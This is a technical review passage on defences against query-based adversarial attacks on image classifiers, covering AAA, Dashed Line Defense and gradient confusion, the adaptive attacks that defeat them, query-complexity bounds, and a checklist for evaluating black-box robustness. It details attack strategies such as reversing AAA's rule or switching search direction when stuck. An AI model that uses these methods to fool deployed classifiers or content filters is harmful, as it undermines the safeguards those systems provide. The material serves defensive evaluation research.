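*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents AAA, a defence that alters the model's scores so that an attacker's useful changes appear to fail. AAA divides the margin into intervals of length 6 and reverses it within each one. In the interval from 0 to 6, a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise, and discards the change. The label stays the same because zero is always at the edge of an interval. AAA also adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely, and adds about 14% to the time per image.

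They compared it with other defences using 2,500 queries of Square Attack, at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the accuracies:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.09% | 77.11% | 9.25% |
| Input noise | 91.05% | 49.15% | 75.32% | 50.54% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 67.44% | 66.30% | 51.11% |
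| AAA | 94.84% | 80.59% | 77.17% | 62.51% |
| AAA and adversarial training | 87.02% | 80.13% | 66.30% | 59.73% |

Adding adversarial training to AAA roughly halved the attack success rate, from 15% to 8% on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 10% on ImageNet, but the loss of accuracy on unaltered images cancelled out the benefit.

An attacker who knows about AAA can reverse the rule and keep the changes that raise the reported margin. With 100 queries, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57%, compared with 81% when the attacker followed the normal rule. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which the reported margin follows a wave and is reversed only some of the time. This version kept 76% accuracy against the reversed rule.

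Dashtbani and colleagues also defeated the wave version, with an attack that switches direction whenever ten attempts in a row fail. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at a radius of 0.05, the attack's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries, up from 115, so AAA still made the search much longer.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, argue that any smooth curve of reported margins has this weakness, because an attacker can work out which way each stretch slopes. Their defence, published in February 2026, cuts each interval into narrow bands that alternate between a high line and a low line. If the true margin is a distance t above the start of an interval of length τ, the reported distance is:

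$$h\tau+(1-h)\,t \;\;\text{in one set of bands,}\qquad h\tau-h\,t \;\;\text{in the others}$$

With their settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, four true margins become:

| True margin | Reported by AAA, first version | Reported by Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 5.55 | 0.45 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 |

With AAA, an attacker who looks for higher values moves steadily from 5.55 down to 3. With Dashed Line Defense, that attacker gets stuck immediately, because the other three values are all below 5.7. An attacker who looks for lower values moves to 5, sees 0.3, and then rejects both 4 and 3. To escape, an attacker usually needs one large change that skips the rest of the interval.

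Fu and colleagues attacked an ordinary WideResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. They changed how Square Attack decides which attempts to keep. Converted from the accuracies they report, the attack success rates are:

| Attacker's rule | No defence | Input noise | AAA, first version | AAA, wave version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improvements | 98.4% | 46.7% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
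| Switch direction when stuck | 94.1% | 44.3% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| Sometimes keep a worse attempt | 41.9% | 43.8% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |

The highest success rate against Dashed Line Defense was 39.1%, lower than the highest against any other defence. But the rule that achieved it is a poor attack, since it succeeded on only 41.9% of images even with no defence. A better-designed adaptive attack might succeed considerably more often.

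They also prove that an attacker who keeps only improvements will almost always fail, even with unlimited queries. For a randomised version of the defence, the chance of success is at most p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋, where p is the chance of landing on the high line and e is the most that one attempt can shift the margin. If p and e are both 0.5, this bound is about 0.05%. The measured 27.7% is far higher, probably because Square Attack's early squares shift the margin by more than 0.5 and some images start less than one interval from the decision boundary.

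Adversarial training could reduce the shift caused by each attempt, but it could also make the network less confident and so bring more images within one interval of the boundary. Fu and colleagues tested only ordinarily trained networks.

### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a related defence. For every query, the defence calculates how the logits would respond to changes in the input. It then returns slightly altered probabilities, chosen so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the true one. The label stays the same, and the calculation adds about 15% to inference time. The probabilities become less reliable, with roughly twice the distortion of AAA.

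With 1,000 queries and a radius of 0.05, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, while AAA reduced it to 43.4%. On an ImageNet transformer, the attack succeeded more often against gradient confusion (33.8%) than against AAA (26.7%). Javeri and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks.

It is not clear why the defence works so well. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the reported scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A small step 28 degrees off still makes 88% as much progress as a step in the true direction, so this error alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall in the success rate.

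The adaptive tests provide little evidence about this defence. On the transformer, the attack succeeded 24.0% of the time when it averaged repeated answers and 30.1% when it switched direction, compared with 33.8% unmodified. Averaging cannot help because gradient confusion returns the same answer each time a query is repeated.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

Logit scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion are all designed to keep the predicted label, so they barely affect decision-based attacks, which need only that label. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence "neither helps nor harms" in this setting. Logit scaling limited Square Attack's success rate to 49% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but RayS, a decision-based attack, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image with the same radius and query budget. RayS would probably do just as well against logit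 scaling.

Chen, Huang and colleagues consider label-only attacks too slow to be a serious threat, but their results support this only for smaller changes to the image. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries per image. The network kept 94.1% accuracy when the changes had an ℓ2 size of 1.5, but only 10.4% at 2.5. At that larger size, Square Attack left the AAA-defended network with 63.5% accuracy, so an attacker would do much better using only the labels.

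Input noise is different because it can change labels near the decision boundary, where many label-only attacks make most of their queries. But none of these defences, including input noise, removes the errors. Chen, Huang and colleagues state that AAA does not protect against transfer attacks or improve worst-case robustness, and that it would raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack in an undesirable way. AAA is therefore a form of masking that can mislead evaluators as well as attackers.

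Because a query-based attack sends many nearly identical inputs, developers can also compare each new input with earlier ones and block users whose inputs are suspiciously similar. The comparison uses only the inputs, so it can also catch label-only searches. But Qin, Fan and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over a long period, which forces the developer to store and search a very long history. The comparison also can't detect a pure transfer attack, which doesn't send a series of similar queries.

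### What theory says about the number of queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries any attacker would need in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker sees only labels but has unlimited computing power and knows the training method and the data distribution. The attacker lacks only the training examples and any random choices made in training. After the queries, the attacker must commit to a plan that assigns a perturbation to every input. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could.

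Suppose that no single plan works on more than a share s of the models that training might have produced. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different plans. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs:

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

If the best plan works on one possible model in a million (s = 10⁻⁶) and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee that the attacker needs at least 1,000 queries, s would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Finding errors takes many queries when the decision boundary is very hard to predict.

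The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the type of model. Głuch and Urbanke consider points on two parallel lines, one for each class. If the classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training example, the boundary zigzags with the positions of the examples, and the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples. If the boundary is a straight line, the attacker can find two points on it by binary search, which determine the whole boundary regardless of the number of examples.

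Defences that alter only the scores do not change the boundary, so they do not change this number of queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that makes the boundary more random and at most doubles the error rate on unaltered inputs. It guarantees a number of queries proportional to the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the perturbation size, where d is the number of input values. Ignoring constants, a guarantee of 1,000 queries for CIFAR-10 images would cover only perturbations about 55,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

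These results have no direct equivalent for adversarially trained deep networks. They also count the queries needed to attack the whole data distribution rather than a single image. An attacker trying to get only one image past a filter may need far fewer.

### Combining the two kinds of defence

Adversarial training and score-altering defences have largely different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. Adversarial training removes errors within its perturbation set that label-only and transfer attacks would otherwise find, and altered scores can still slow a score-based search outside that set. Chen, Huang and colleagues attacked an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with ℓ2 changes of size 2.5, and adding AAA raised the network's accuracy under Square Attack from 25.2% to 73.7%. They used the ordinary version of Square Attack, and an attacker who switched the direction of the search would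 probably do better.

Combining adversarial training with score-altering defences still leaves a model vulnerable to attackers who use only labels and search outside the perturbation set. For example, an attacker can find a misclassified image by trying a few random rotations or shifts, without seeing any scores. Altering the scores does not hide these errors, and adversarial training against small pixel changes does not remove them.

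Developers could close part of this gap by using query-based attacks for the inner maximisation. Engstrom and colleagues successfully used a similar method, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts.

For pixel changes, the same approach would take a lot of computation. Seven PGD steps take seven forward and seven backward passes, while a 1,000-query Square Attack takes 1,000 forward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the Square Attack needs nearly fifty times as much computation for each training image. The approach would probably also add little robustness against small ℓ∞ changes, where PGD already finds most of the errors that queries find. The extra computation is easier to justify for changes that gradient attacks are bad at finding, such as altering a few pixels by a large amount.

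## What to check before claiming black-box robustness

Researchers have often overestimated how robust their models are. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference that claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluators the following year, but Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, count 13 later defences whose evaluations overstated robustness.

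Black-box robustness is harder to establish than white-box robustness because the evaluator has to find out both whether errors exist inside the perturbation set and how many queries an attacker needs to reach them. No fixed list of tests can settle either question. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences fail some items.

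### State the claim

"Robust to black-box attacks" is too vague to test. Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down:

- what the model returns (labels, all the scores, or scores for the top few classes);
- what the attacker already has, such as surrogate models or training data;
- whether any wrong answer counts as a success, or only a particular one;
- the perturbation set;
- the query budget for each input, and how many inputs the attacker can try.

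It is easy to forget how many inputs an attacker can choose from. If an attack succeeds on 2% of pictures, an attacker who needs one particular picture to pass a content filter has a 2% chance, but one who needs any of 50 pictures to pass has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the successes are independent.

Carlini and colleagues also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when claiming only black-box robustness. A developer may keep some values secret, but only if they are easy to replace and queries don't reveal them. A fixed random vector added to the model's scores fails this test, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones.

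### Run strong white-box attacks

White-box attacks usually take the least computation to find out whether errors exist. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a radius of 8/255, whereas black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. A query-based attacker might later find an error that a white-box attack has already found.

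White-box tests alone are not enough, because an evaluator can run only a few of the possible attacks, and masked gradients may cause those to fail. Mahmood et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend testing with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

The white-box attack should differ from the one used in training because, as Dong and colleagues note, a model can overfit to the attack it was trained against. Carlini and colleagues suggest using at least ten random starting points and doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate no longer rises.

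The choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one CIFAR-10 network 89.48% accurate. The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced its accuracy to zero. That loss is a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

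$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the predicted class and the DLR loss unchanged. But the probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero.

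### Run score-based and decision-based attacks

An evaluator needs both score-based and label-only attacks because each can fail for its own reasons. A defence that rounds or alters the scores can stop a score-based attack. Carlini and colleagues note that label-only attacks are much slower, but that a defence is less likely to block them by accident.

The attacks should also search in different ways. NES and SPSA are so similar that running both adds little. Square Attack or RayS is a better second choice. For an adversarially trained model, at least one attack should exploit a flat decision boundary, as GeoDA and CGBA do. Testing with HopSkipJump alone could make such a model look harder to attack than it is.

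The evaluator should then compare the results input by input. Suppose PGD fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images and Square Attack fools it on 300, including 40 where PGD failed. PGD has then missed errors on at least 4% of the images, even though the totals look normal because the white-box attack did better. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few such cases.

### Look for signs of masking

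A query-based attack that beats a white-box attack is one of five warning signs described by Athalye and colleagues:

| Warning sign | Why a working attack should not produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many steps can reach any point that one step can |
| A query-based attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can run the same queries |
| An attack with no size limit still fails on some inputs | The attacker could replace the input with one from another class |
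| Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses | Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, while gradients should |
| A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

Each sign means that the attack needs improving. Until then, the evaluator should report the lower accuracy and treat even that as too high.

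The absence of these signs is weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues suggest randomly sampling 100,000 or more points around an input, but errors can occupy too small a part of the perturbation set for that many points to be likely to hit one. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

Standard adversarial training does well on these tests. Athalye and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues checked for all five signs in their evaluation. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network themselves, it remained 47% accurate, and they concluded that its training did not obscure the gradients.

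### What AutoAttack covers

Many researchers use AutoAttack as their standard test. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** takes 100 steps. It begins with steps of twice the permitted radius and halves them when progress slows, returning to the best point found so far.
- **Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
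- **FAB**, another white-box attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** runs once, with 5,000 queries.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports how each part performed on about 50 defended models. The table shows the accuracy that remained for four of them:

| Network | Strongest white-box attack | Square Attack | All four combined |
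|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard PGD training | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| CIFAR-10, k-Winner-Take-All | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, standard PGD training | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Square Attack adds most to white-box attacks on models with misleading gradients. It beat every white-box attack on the k-Winner-Take-All network and on eight of the nine MNIST models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks. They then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once on the k-Winner-Take-All network, whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

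Testing only with Square Attack can overstate a defence's robustness to black-box attacks. In Chen and Gu's tests of the adversarial interpolation network, accuracy was about 22 percentage points higher under Square Attack than under RayS.

AutoAttack is also poorly suited to measuring black-box robustness directly. It includes no label-only, transfer or hybrid attack. By default it runs Square Attack last, and only on images for which the white-box attacks failed, so its results do not show how often Square Attack would succeed alone. An evaluator making a black-box claim should run Square Attack separately on every image, with several restarts and the full query budget.

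Randomness can defeat the whole set. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The model lost only a few points of accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts, but an attack that replaced the misleading part of the gradient succeeded on nearly every image.

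Square Attack was partly effective against a single model of this kind. The researchers then built a system that chose one of three such models at random for each query, and its changing answers disrupted Square Attack too. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the system was 90.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

AutoAttack warns users about random models, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The version AutoAttack recommends for random models contains only gradient attacks, which also fail here. A model can even be random by accident if a developer forgets to switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first, confirming that the attack works, and then switching the randomness back on. Croce and colleagues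 exclude random models from their leaderboard, along with models that have zero gradients or run an optimisation for every input.

### Plant an error and see whether the attack finds it

An attack that finds nothing may be facing a robust model or may simply be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two cases by changing the model so that an error certainly exists. For each test image:

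1. Draw random points well inside the ε-ball, and a few on its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another.
3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it does not, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered model, starting from the original image.

Every edge point is now an error the attacker can reach. An attack passes if it finds an error for at least 95% of the images. The evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If an attack succeeds on 96% of images and random guessing on 10%, the attack can find errors that are hard to hit by chance. If random guessing succeeds on 90%, the test was too easy to be informative.

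The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the new boundary closer to the planted errors. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. A test that is too hard would reject attacks that work well on the real model.

The researchers applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. One attack found the planted error for only 4% of images. They traced this to a coding mistake that let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After they corrected the mistake and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error. It also reduced the real model's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

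Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random guessing already succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot reveal this kind of error because the altered model classifies every starting image correctly.

The method suits black-box evaluations because it works with any attack, including label-only ones. However, the baseline for an attack that makes 10,000 queries is 10,000 random guesses, so the planted errors must be harder to hit by chance than in a test of 100-step PGD.

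### Check how a gradient attack failed

Pintor and colleagues offer a cheaper check that examines the attack's progress instead of changing the model. They define six indicators and a remedy for each:

| Indicator | What the evaluator observes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Replace the faulty component's gradient with an approximation |
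| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 very close points differs by 10% or more on average | Average over the randomness or over nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an error but returned a later, harmless point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or change their size |
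| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy but not the real model | Attack the complete model |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks gradients and stability on a few inputs before running the attack, since a problem with either would make a full run pointless. The next three checks come after the attack. The evaluator runs the unconstrained test last, if the attack still fails for no apparent reason.

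None of the indicators appeared when PGD attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 48%. Four indicators appeared on a k-Winner-Take-All network. Applying the remedies lowered that network's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%, while the two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 35% and 28%. Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used software libraries.

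Pintor and colleagues also tested six recent robust models and found that Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on some images for every model. They call those evaluations unreliable. The failures are a reason to improve the attack, but they do not show how many errors lie inside the much smaller ε-ball. For the top three models on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard, adding another strong white-box attack lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure by at most 0.06 points.

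These indicators apply to gradient attacks, but some of the same faults can affect query-based attacks. For example, a label-only attack can also stop too early or discard its best result. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may still succeed even if no indicator appears.

### Plot success against queries

A single success rate doesn't show how quickly an attack works. The evaluator should plot the share of inputs fooled against the number of queries, up to the claimed budget and preferably beyond it. If the curve is still rising at 10,000 queries, the result supports a robustness claim only up to that budget.

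The average number of queries per successful attack is a poor substitute. Suppose an attacker tries 100 images on each of two models and gives up on an image after 10,000 queries:

| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Images fooled | 90 | 10 |
| Average queries for those images | 1,000 | 200 |
| Queries spent on failures | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Total queries per image fooled | 2,111 | 90,200 |

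Query counts need to include failed attempts. When they do, the attacker uses over 40 times as many queries per success against the trained model. The average over successful attacks alone makes that model seem five times easier to fool, because the attack now succeeds only on the easy images.

For attacks that search for the smallest harmful change, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting its mean or median size. The evaluator should report that size for both models at every query budget, alongside the robustness gain, because a low ratio alone can be misleading, as in Rahmati and colleagues' results.

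Both comparisons need a control, which is an undefended network with the same architecture and training data, attacked with the same settings. If the attack fails on the control, the attack is faulty. If it succeeds equally often on both networks, adversarial training has not helped against that attacker. Without a control, even a very high attack success rate is hard to interpret, as with the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 against defended language models.

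### Test other changes, other surrogates and the whole system

A claim of general robustness also needs tests outside the perturbation set used in training. Carlini and colleagues suggest rotations and shifts, common image damage such as blur, and increasing amounts of random noise. They add that the developer must not train on these changes if the tests are meant to measure general robustness. For an adversarially trained model, the evaluator should also try changing a few pixels by a large amount and adding smooth, low-frequency patterns. A query-based search is often the best way to test these.

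Transfer and hybrid attacks need suitable surrogates. Carlini and colleagues recommend a model as similar as possible to the target, the undefended version of the target, a strong adversarially trained model, and combinations of several models. Croce and colleagues found that altered images transferred well between robust models but poorly from robust models to ordinary ones. They also reported strong transfer from ordinary models to robust ones, but *RobustBlack* found ordinary surrogates almost useless against robust targets. Using both kinds of surrogate avoids having to guess which result will apply.

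The attack must also run against the complete system. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that compressed each image before classifying it. Its developers had tested it with altered images built using the network without the compression step, and the defended model was still 74% accurate on those images. Accuracy fell to about 1% under an attack that took the compression into account.

The same applies to score alteration, filters that reject suspicious inputs, and limits on repeated queries. The evaluator should ask how an informed attacker would respond to each, for example by ignoring the scores or spreading queries over several accounts. If the system can reject inputs, the evaluator must also report how many unaltered inputs it rejects, since a system that rejected everything would never misclassify an input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) accepts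 that techniques used in broken defences may still improve robustness, but argues that claiming an improvement requires a strong evaluation adapted to the defence.

### Combine the attacks and count the inputs

Different attacks often succeed on different inputs. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. One attack fools it on 8 of them and another on 6, with 3 images in common. Together they fool it on 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 images, so the robust accuracy is 89%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 92%, and averaging the two would give 93%.

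In general, for n inputs and a set of attacks A:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathrm{correct}\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

The function "correct" is 1 if the model classifies the altered input correctly and 0 otherwise, so one successful attack is enough to count an input as broken.

A black-box claim has to account for the extra queries needed to run more than one attack. If each attack in the example used 5,000 queries per image, an attacker would need up to 10,000 to run both. The 89% is then a measured result for a budget of 10,000 queries and a cautious estimate for a budget of 5,000, because an attacker with only 5,000 would have to guess which attack to try on each image.

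The number of test inputs also limits the claim. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails on all n randomly chosen inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails on all 100 test inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 1% would take 299 trials without a success. Several tests of language models used 40 harmful requests, so the true rate could be as high as about 7% even if every attack failed.

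The success rate estimated from the 11 successes in the example is also uncertain. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about 6% to 19%, so the robust accuracy could be between about 81% and 94%. These ranges assume that the test inputs resemble those attackers will use. They also cover only the attacks that the evaluator ran, and a larger sample would not correct for a weak attack.

### Match the claim to the evidence

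| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model resists the gradient attacks tested | Many-step attacks with several losses and random starts, run until they converge, including at least one not used in training |
| The model has few errors inside the perturbation set | White-box attacks adapted to the model, plus score-based and label-only attacks, combined for each input; no signs of masking; attacks that find planted errors |
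| No allowed change can fool the model on these inputs | A mathematical proof for each input, since no number of failed attacks is enough |
| An attacker who sees scores rarely succeeds within Q queries | Success curves up to Q for score-based attacks that search differently, label-only attacks, and hybrid attacks with ordinary and robust surrogates |
| An attacker who sees only labels rarely succeeds within Q queries | Success curves up to Q for several label-only attacks, including one suited to flat boundaries |
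| Adversarial training made query-based attacks harder | The same attacks and budgets on an otherwise identical ordinary model, with success curves and absolute perturbation sizes for both |
| The model resists transfer attacks | Images built on ordinary models, adversarially trained models, combinations of models, and a copy made by querying the target |
| The model resists changes it was not trained on | A separate search for each kind of change, and for combinations of them |
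| An attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of inputs | No successes on at least 299 randomly chosen inputs, or a larger sample if there are any |
| The deployed system resists black-box attackers | The relevant tests above on the complete system, with attacks adapted to every component and a realistic limit on queries and inputs |
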